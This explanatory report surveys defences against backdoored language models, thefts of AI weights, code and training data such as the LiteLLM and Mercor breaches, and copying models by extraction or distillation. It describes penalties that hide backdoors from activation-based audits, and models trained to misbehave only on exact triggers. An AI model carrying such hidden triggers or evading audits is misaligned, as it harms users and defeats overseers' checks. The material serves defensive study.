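The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, write 518 groups of ten test prompts without telling it about any backdoor. They then ranked the groups by score for each suspect model. In all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the real trigger were 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal on the direction-based score.

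An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so in practice it matters more whether related groups reach the top of the ranking. On a scale where 1 means the top ten groups are the best possible choice, the eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with 0.02 or less for a random order. The researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include some. That assumption is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for narrower subjects.

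If the trigger is an arbitrary password, no ordinary prompt resembles it. In two models where a secret string switched off all refusals, the method could not identify the string. The groups it ranked highest were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and other crimes, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. However, two models trained separately would differ somewhat on such requests even without tampering.

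The results also depend on the anchor. When the researchers replaced an anchor from the suspect's own model family with one from another family, the trigger score fell from 10.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for one backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for another. For one of the two, no relevant group remained in the top ten on the direction-based score. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the method's performance on much larger models is unknown.

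The researchers tested an attacker who knew about the method, but only on the Harry Potter backdoor. This attacker added a penalty during training to keep the suspect's activations close to the public anchor's. The table shows the version that applied the penalty to both ordinary prompts and near-misses.

| Strength of penalty | Backdoor fires when it should | Backdoor fires when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group out of 518 |
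|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker cannot hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the subject at every strength of the penalty, and an unreliable backdoor is enough for some attackers. If each attempt had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, 32 attempts would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. The penalty did make the backdoor less precise, so ordinary testing is more likely to expose it.

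### Searching without a clean model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied an auditor who has a model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were obeying harmful requests, answering in a very negative tone, labelling harmful messages as safe, and disparaging a named person.

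They compared four ways to recover a trigger. Three of them start with a string of tokens and improve it step by step, using the model's gradients to estimate which changes will make the unwanted behaviour more likely. None of these three methods ever recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

The fourth method, a token look-up, is much simpler. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

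This shows that a trigger often stands out once it is on the list of candidates, but the researchers had put it there themselves. They also inserted candidates at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Someone looking for a one-token trigger could try a model's whole vocabulary, though this would take some computing power. For two-token triggers, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10 billion pairs, and testing each pair with 150 prompts would require 1.5 trillion answers.

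A string's ranking first can also be weak evidence of a backdoor. In one version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 that labelled harmful messages as safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97 per cent of the random candidates also changed the label. In another Qwen3 model, which obeyed harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other strings worked better. In either case, an auditor would learn that the model is easy to manipulate, which is a reason not to release it, but would not learn whether someone had planted a backdoor.

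To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how the model's refusal signal depends jointly on its weights and its input. If B is the strength of that signal, θ the weights and x the input, they calculate σ, the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives ∂²B/∂θ∂x. For the other planted behaviours, they replace the refusal signal with a matching one. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, so σ falls. Their test is the ratio

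ρ = σ with the candidate / σ without it

Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. But the paper gives 0.70 as the cut-off when it describes the method, so the threshold needs to be tested on models that weren't used to choose it.

The look-up worked better on meaningful triggers. The researchers trained one model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97 per cent. An auditor could therefore find such a backdoor by trying a related name. However, the researchers think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words, and a list of tokens would not contain those triggers.

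They also noticed that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, by up to 10 per cent compared with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. They suggest that defenders watch for such shifts, but their auditor has no matching clean model to compare with.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors from tools that inspect a model's internal activity. They trained "ghost backdoors" using a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version on clean prompts. This method resembles the attack in the Harry Potter experiment, but it worked better for one behaviour, a negative tone. Those backdoors fired on about 68 per cent of triggered prompts and 3 per cent of others. These figures exclude models with 8 billion parameters, where the penalty ruined the model's general abilities.

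The penalty cut the success rate for obeying harmful requests from about 39 per cent to 9 per cent, so whether an attacker can hide a backdoor this way may depend on the behaviour it triggers. The researchers did not test activation-matched fine-tuning on these models, which would be a useful check on the claim that hiding a backdoor destroys it.

### Code models and studies of internal features

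Code-completion models pose a different problem for scanners. A poisoned model can write the same vulnerability with different variable names each time, while a clean model often repeats standard code word for word. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that BAIT often fails for this reason. Even when they gave it the first token of the planted code, it recovered the rest in only 42.9 per cent of 84 poisoned models.

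The tool CodeScan only needs to query the model it is checking. The defender names a type of vulnerability and supplies harmless, unfinished programs where it could occur. CodeScan adds one token at a time to the end of these programs and lets the model continue. It reduces the results to their structure, ignoring details such as variable names, and looks for structures that recur. A language model then judges whether a recurring structure is vulnerable.

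CodeScan was more than 97 per cent accurate on 117 models, the largest of which had 34 billion parameters. It doesn't search for a trigger, so it can also detect poisoning that doesn't use one. But the tests covered three well-known types of vulnerability, and the tool checks only for types that the defender has named.

Other researchers have tried to find the trigger for a known behaviour by studying a model's internal activity, which requires access to its weights. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This requires the defender to be able to train the model as well as read its weights.

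*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines what happens inside a model between the trigger and the response. The researchers used models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly.

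However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Suppressing certain features elsewhere in the model could stop it from switching languages, and activating some of them could cause the switch without a trigger. A defender who disables a feature that responds to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working. The study also started with known triggers, so its method is more useful for investigating a backdoor than for discovering one.

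A feature that detects a trigger can still serve as an alarm while a model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Even without examples of the trigger, the probes in controlled tests had a more than 99 per cent chance of rating a randomly chosen prompt that would set off a backdoor as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A service that handles millions of ordinary prompts a day could still have many false alarms. A probe also can't show that a model is free of backdoors before release, because it reacts only when the trigger appears.

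### Repairing a poisoned model

A company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model can use another model, but a developer that has paid for pretraining has more reason to attempt a repair. If the developer knows the trigger, it can train the model to behave normally when the trigger appears. It should then test variants of the trigger too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

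Training a model against a rough guess at its trigger can make the backdoor harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this happened in *Sleeper Agents* with adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. A model can learn from such training to misbehave only when it sees its exact trigger.

Some methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training alters a model's internal activity to push it towards bad behaviour, then trains it to behave well despite the change. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, but limits the claim to a defined set of threats. The result doesn't show that the method would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

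Pruning deletes parts of the network, on the assumption that a backdoor occupies a small area while general ability is spread out. Hughes and colleagues found that whether this holds depends on the planted behaviour. For backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads cut the average success rate from about 21 per cent to 10 per cent, and removing half of the MLP layers cut it to 7 per cent. But the models also lost about a quarter of their score on MMLU, a loss few developers would accept for a partial repair.

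For backdoors that produced a negative tone, removing half of either component cut the success rate from 46 per cent to about 26 per cent, with a similar loss of general ability. When the researchers pruned 90 per cent, the measured success rate rose to between 61 and 81 per cent, while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. The backdoor may have survived, but the automated judge may also have misclassified a broken model's output as negative. None of these backdoors was designed to withstand pruning, so an attacker who expected pruning might build a more resistant one.

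*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) is based on the idea that different backdoors share some internal mechanisms. The defender plants a dummy backdoor and uses it to remove the unknown one. *LLM Forensics* gives this idea some support, since its researchers expect other backdoors to divide the work among features in a similar way. The pruning results are a reason for caution, because backdoors for different behaviours responded differently to the same treatment. An attacker who knew about the method would have reason to plant a backdoor that shares as little as possible with the dummies defenders normally use.

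## How weights, code and training material leave a developer's systems

Stealing a model, code or training data leaves the developer's copy unchanged. The model still works, customers notice nothing, and a scanner has nothing to find, whereas it might find something in a poisoned model. The only evidence is in records of who read the files or sent them elsewhere, so the theft goes unnoticed unless the developer keeps such records and someone looks at them.

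### Why copying attracts little attention

Thieves often log in with an employee's password or access token, which a program presents in place of a password. Either works for anyone who holds it, so the log shows the employee's account reading files that the employee is allowed to read. In October 2026 hackers used stolen credentials to take source code from Meta's repositories on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, as Kovacs reported in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (2026).

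Credentials are digital files too, so the originals still work after someone copies them. PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download libraries, issues tokens that stay valid for a long time. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), a thief can use a stolen token much later, even if the owner never detected the theft.

A breach outside AI shows that a thief with one working login can go unnoticed for months. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) describes a breach at Perry Johnson, a medical transcription company, that exposed data on more than 13 million people. New York's attorney general found that the hackers got in with an employee's credentials. The company's software recorded their movements, but allegedly nobody had configured it to alert the security team. The theft lasted two months, and the company allegedly learned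 of it from the hackers.

AI developers also have to let many people read valuable files. Researchers load weights to test them, engineers work on the training code, and contractors need instructions for writing example answers. Suppliers keep some of this material on their own machines, where the developer can't see the logs. An authorised person copying a file looks like ordinary work, at least until the file leaves the developer's systems.

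### The LiteLLM and Mercor case

The best-documented recent case began with LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program use AI services from many companies through one interface. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. One user was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

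The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, first tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their release process. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates that compromise to 19 March 2026. According to *Security Townhall Updates* by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), it spread to LiteLLM because the project had not fixed which version of Trivy it used and ran the scanner in the same environment as the release process, which held permanent publishing credentials. The tampered scanner could therefore read the credentials, and the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing the project's public source code.

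Those versions searched each machine for database passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled the project's own. The company that first reported the malware to PyPI found it by luck, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A bug made the malware start copy after copy of itself until an engineer's computer crashed, and the engineer investigated. Without the bug, it would have run unnoticed in the background, and people would probably have installed it for longer.

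Accounts of the attack differ on its date and duration. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives the date as 27 March and the duration as roughly 40 minutes. But LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the first upload to 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and FutureSearch recorded a second upload 13 minutes later. The wrong date, 27 March, also appears in a lawsuit against Mercor. It may come from a similar attack on another library, Telnyx, which took place that day.

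LiteLLM also says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more reliable, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and its timeline is more detailed. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so the packages must still have been available after 40 minutes.

The difference in duration also explains two conflicting download counts. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads during the whole 152-minute attack. Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996, relayed by Willison (2026) in *LiteLLM Hack*, covers only 46 minutes. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would be about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes, so nearly half of installs probably fetched the newest version automatically, while the rest were presumably pinned to an older one. Neither count measures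 the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may download the same library many times a day.

About a week after the attack, Mercor became the first organisation to acknowledge being affected by the campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected and said that outside investigators were examining the breach. Lapsus$, an extortion group, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. The table separates what Mercor had confirmed by late April from what others said.

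| Statement | Who made it | Mercor's position |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack led to a breach at Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| The thieves took up to four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database | Lapsus$ | Not confirmed |
| The stolen files include internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors | Lapsus$, which published samples | Not confirmed |
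| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud | A plaintiff in a class action | Disputes the claims in the lawsuits |
| The thieves may have obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret projects | Unconfirmed reports online | No comment |

The Next Web writes that Mercor found the breach had exposed four terabytes, but attributes its account of the contents to court filings and the hackers' claims. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that Mercor had confirmed neither the authenticity nor the scale of the leak. The Record reported that the group claimed hundreds of gigabytes. An extortion group has reason to exaggerate, although the samples suggest it did have some of Mercor's files.

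Even if the figure of four terabytes is correct, it is a poor measure of what the AI laboratories lost. About three of those terabytes would be interview recordings and identity documents. A short set of instructions for annotators takes up almost no space, but a competitor could learn from it which kinds of answer a laboratory is trying to reward.

*AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated the breach, which a spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI also investigated but continued its projects. The laboratories were concerned that the stolen files might reveal how they select data, label it and plan their training. They could not determine this from their own logs because the files were on Mercor's systems. Several competitors also used Mercor, so one breach could expose material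 from all of them.

The breach seems to have done limited commercial damage to Mercor. Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, but by July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion.

Other victims took longer to identify. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. In the five months before that analysis, the thieves may have known more about who was exposed than many of the companies did. A company's presence in the archive doesn't prove that anyone later broke into its systems.

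Public hubs also hold material from many developers. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, one such hub, exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but on 21 October that process "built, signed and published" another malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). This time the cause was a key that the developers had accidentally exposed and then failed to revoke.

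The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the LiteLLM project's investigation of the attack. On 27 May the team exposed the master key to an experimental service by putting a file containing it in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used it to obtain a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. That token gave full access to every repository.

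The attacker then obtained tokens for two engineers and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed a rule that required approval from an account locked to a particular device. LiteLLM said in an early account, parts of which it later corrected, that the attacker also used a third engineer's account to delete records of the release. Help Net Security notes that this limited the logs available to investigators.

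The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes and received roughly 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run.

The attacker had the owner's access for 11 days before releasing the malicious package. Someone who only wanted to copy private files could have done so in that time without publishing anything. The victims would then have had no package to investigate, and the forgotten key might still be valid.

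### Employees and broad internal access

In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a Reuters report republished by NDTV in November, a court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Reuters also reports that he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for an AI start-up there. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charge, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

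The recorder was allegedly meant to capture conversations, not weights or code, so the document search is more relevant to theft of files. If the allegation is true, an employee asked an internal tool for internal documents, which is what the company provided it for. A log of the request might have looked suspicious only to someone who knew why he was asking.

In another insider case, a jury in January 2026 found a former Google employee guilty of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Police had arrested him in March 2024.

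Five people familiar with OpenAI's security also told Reuters that some employees had been warning the company's leaders and board about it since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These employees believed that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in Slack, a workplace messaging service.

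The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, since an intruder could have spent weeks looking for anything useful. AI agents can now search that much material, so broad access is riskier than when the company chose it.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only part of its code and no model weights. It also said it now regularly reviews its internal tools, which three of Reuters's sources said it had not done in the past. One source said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August.

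The employees' account and OpenAI's reply could both be accurate, because a company can guard its weights closely while leaving much of its code and research open to most of its staff. Reuters's sources are anonymous, and some of their complaints concern practices that OpenAI says it has changed. But an outside test supports the employees' concern about the shared repository. In July, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They also gained access to internal systems, including the repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

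In an earlier intrusion, in 2023, an outsider took details of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, from the company. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to all staff, which means that those channels contained the details. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, afterwards sent some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

In late October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. In its statement, Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user records, but neither confirmed nor denied that Cathedral had seen the technical discussions.

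Both companies have reasons to keep information fairly open. Many of their researchers come from universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely, and an open culture helps with recruitment and new ideas. Restrictions also slow people down every day, while nobody sees the thefts they prevent. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI companies' leaders care more about moving fast than about being secure.

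### Accidental releases

Model weights can leak without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied and were approved. Each of them received a complete copy and could pass it on. About a week later, someone posted a link to a copy on the forum 4chan. Meta could ask websites to take the files down, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

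That leak is now mainly of historical interest, since Meta deliberately published the weights of later Llama models. But it remains a clear example of permanently losing control of weights, because a company can't revoke a copy on someone else's computer the way it can cancel a stolen password.

In 2026 Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, by mistake. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*, says that the leak was not a hack and that the code could help future attackers. Claude Code runs on a user's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. The source code shows how the tool prepares those requests and carries out the model's commands, but doesn't contain the model's weights. Someone could use the code to look for weaknesses in Claude Code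 or to build a similar tool, though they would still need a model to run that tool.

Mistakes like these tend to be discovered quickly, because strangers find the files and talk about them. An exposed credential can go unnoticed for much longer, as LiteLLM's master key did. In March 2026 LiteLLM also reported a bug that could write customers' access keys into logs in readable form. Anyone allowed to read those logs could have copied the keys, and LiteLLM said the duration of the exposure was unknown.

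### How much is known about stolen weights

None of the 2026 cases above involves a confirmed theft of model weights. The thieves took credentials, source code, messages and personal data. On 30 September US Representative Ro Khanna wrote to AI laboratories asking about all known attempts at theft, and Reuters noted that few cases are publicly known.

This could mean that such thefts are rare, or that most of them stay hidden. The public learns of a theft from the developer only if the developer detects it and then discloses it. If d is the chance that the developer detects a theft and r the chance that it discloses a detected theft, each theft becomes public with probability dr. If N thefts are independent, the chance that none becomes public is (1 − dr)ᴺ.

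For example, if developers detected a fifth of thefts and disclosed a quarter of those, each theft would have a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. The table compares that case with two more optimistic ones. The percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows the real rates.

| Chance that a theft becomes public | No public cases after 1 theft | After 5 thefts | After 10 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
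| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

In the first row, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten thefts would produce no public cases, so a lack of cases would barely distinguish one theft from ten. In the last row, a lack of cases would be strong evidence against ten thefts. Thefts may also not be independent. A group that has avoided detection at one laboratory may use the same method at another, which makes several hidden thefts more likely than the formula would give.

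The known cases give some reason to think detection is unreliable. FutureSearch found the March malware because it crashed a computer. Lapsus$ advertised its theft from Mercor, and someone posted LLaMA's weights on a public forum. Hacktron and Cathedral reported their own intrusions. These attackers made mistakes or wanted attention. A foreign government or a competitor that wanted to run a stolen model would have every reason to avoid mistakes and attention.

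Developers also have reasons not to disclose what they detect. A company preparing to sell shares may not want investors to know that someone else has its main product. US states generally require companies to notify people whose personal data is stolen, but a file of weights contains no customer's address or Social Security number, so its theft may not trigger that requirement. A developer may also decide that it has nothing definite to report if it is unsure whether an intruder with access to the weights copied them.

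Weights may be harder to steal than passwords, because developers can keep them in fewer places and the files are large. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. But a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, slightly less than the archive of stolen data that Hudson Rock analysed. Running a large model also requires expensive hardware, so fewer people have a use for a stolen one. Thieves who sold access to the model would risk someone recognising its answers, though those who used it only on their own machines would not.

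Complete answers to Khanna would supply some of the missing disclosure, at least for the laboratories he wrote to. They would not reveal thefts that a laboratory had not detected, and a list of known attempts probably includes more clumsy attempts than successful ones. It would also help to know how long each laboratory keeps records of who has read the weights, and whether anyone has searched those records for signs of copying.

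## Copying a model by querying it

Model extraction requires only a customer account, not access to the files that hold the weights, because every answer reveals something about the model. A few answers can be enough to work out all the weights of a very simple model. Researchers have recovered only one layer of a commercial language model this way, so companies that want to copy one use distillation, which reproduces the model's behaviour without recovering its weights.

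### Solving for the weights

Exact extraction is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β))

A customer can reverse the conversion, because ln(p/(1 − p)) equals the total inside the brackets. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation. The model has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitable answers determine it completely, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out. With two inputs, three answers are enough:

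| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What the copier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | β = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | w₁ = −1 + 2 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 1 | w₂ = 1 + 2 = 3 |

The copier can now predict the answer for any other input. For (1, 1) the total is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.881. This method works only if the three queried inputs do not lie on a straight line. If the third query had been (2, 0), the copier could have predicted its answer from the first two and would have learned nothing about w₂.

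Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on Amazon's prediction service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. One logistic regression took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy, and another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. They also copied two decision trees on another service, BigML, using a different method that traced each tree's branches from its confidence values. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

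An obvious defence is to return only the yes or no, without the probability. The researchers then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but they could still build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs.

Equation-solving doesn't work on large language models. According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, the method takes one to four queries per parameter, and the attacker has to know the model's architecture. A model with 70 billion parameters would need at least 70 billion queries, even if anyone could solve the resulting equations.

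### One layer of a production model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers could still recover part of a commercial language model exactly. The attack targeted the last layer, which turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, but h is usually only a few thousand.

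This difference in size lets an attacker learn about the layer. If h were 2, every list of 100,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, and anyone with two different answers could construct the rest. In a real model, the researchers collect answers to random prompts until each new one is a mixture of earlier ones. The number of independent answers is then h. They estimated 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model for which they could check the true value, 2,048.

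An attacker can also use the same answers to recover the layer's weight matrix, W, but only in the form W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The researchers proved that the scores alone are not enough to recover W exactly, because different weights can produce identical scores.

Commercial services did not return all the scores, typically giving only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. But some also let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token, and by combining these two features, the researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the whole last layer of its ada and babbage models for less than $20. They found h for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200 and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak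 Proprietary Information*, separately estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's h to be about 4,096.

The attack could not recover the rest of the network, and nobody can run a model from its last layer alone. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, this layer has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), just under 2 per cent of the total. In the 65-billion version, the share is about 0.4 per cent. A competitor would mainly have learned the model's width, a clue to its overall size, which OpenAI and Google were keeping secret. Carlini and colleagues also explain why earlier methods for copying whole networks don't extend to language models. Those methods rely on changing an input very slightly, which is impossible with tokens, and they can't handle components such as attention.

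After the researchers reported the weakness, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Such changes can inconvenience honest customers, who use probabilities to judge how confident a model is and adjust scores to stop it from using certain words.

The same weakness can also help a model's owner. Finlayson and colleagues showed that one complete list of scores is enough to identify the model that produced it. An owner could use this to recognise stolen weights running in another company's service, if the service returned enough information. This method wouldn't detect a distilled copy, because a distilled copy has its own last layer.

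### What distillation copies

Developers routinely distil their own models, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers to get a cheaper version. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its models' outputs without permission, and OpenAI's terms have a similar restriction with some exceptions.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes four things a copier can get from a teacher:

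- new training examples, such as tasks with worked solutions;
- reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer;
- data cleaning, in which the teacher removes errors and duplicates from the copier's own data;
- grades for the student's answers, which the copier uses as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Reasoning traces are valuable because a student model can learn much more from them than from answers alone. If a difficult problem has the answer 12, a student trained only on the answer may memorise it. A 2,000-token trace also contains the choice of method, the intermediate results and perhaps a mistake and its correction. The student learns to predict each of these and can then use the same steps on other problems.

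Many developers hide their models' reasoning traces for this reason. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek got around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. The result may differ from the reasoning Claude would have used, but a student model can still learn from it.

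Copying a model doesn't necessarily require many answers from it. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples. They then used these examples to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

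The student's weights differ from the teacher's, and its architecture may too. It learns most about the subjects the copier asked about, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. Anthropic considers a distilled model unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, which is plausible if the copier collects only helpful answers, because the training data then contains no examples of when to refuse.

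### What the US companies reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used commercial proxy services, which resell access through their own accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
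|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewriting politically sensitive answers | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer | Request metadata matching public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

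The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, a mean of about 670 per account. Over three months, that is seven or eight a day, fewer than many programmers would use. A single prompt can look ordinary too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaign became visible only when Anthropic saw tens of thousands of variations arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

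However, activity per account varied widely around this mean. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If there were between 200 and 1,000, they averaged 3,400 to 17,000 exchanges each, so some of them may have stood out. The proxy services also had other customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones, which would make even a busy account harder to classify.

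Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a sudden switch could help a provider link accounts, although many honest customers also try new models right away.

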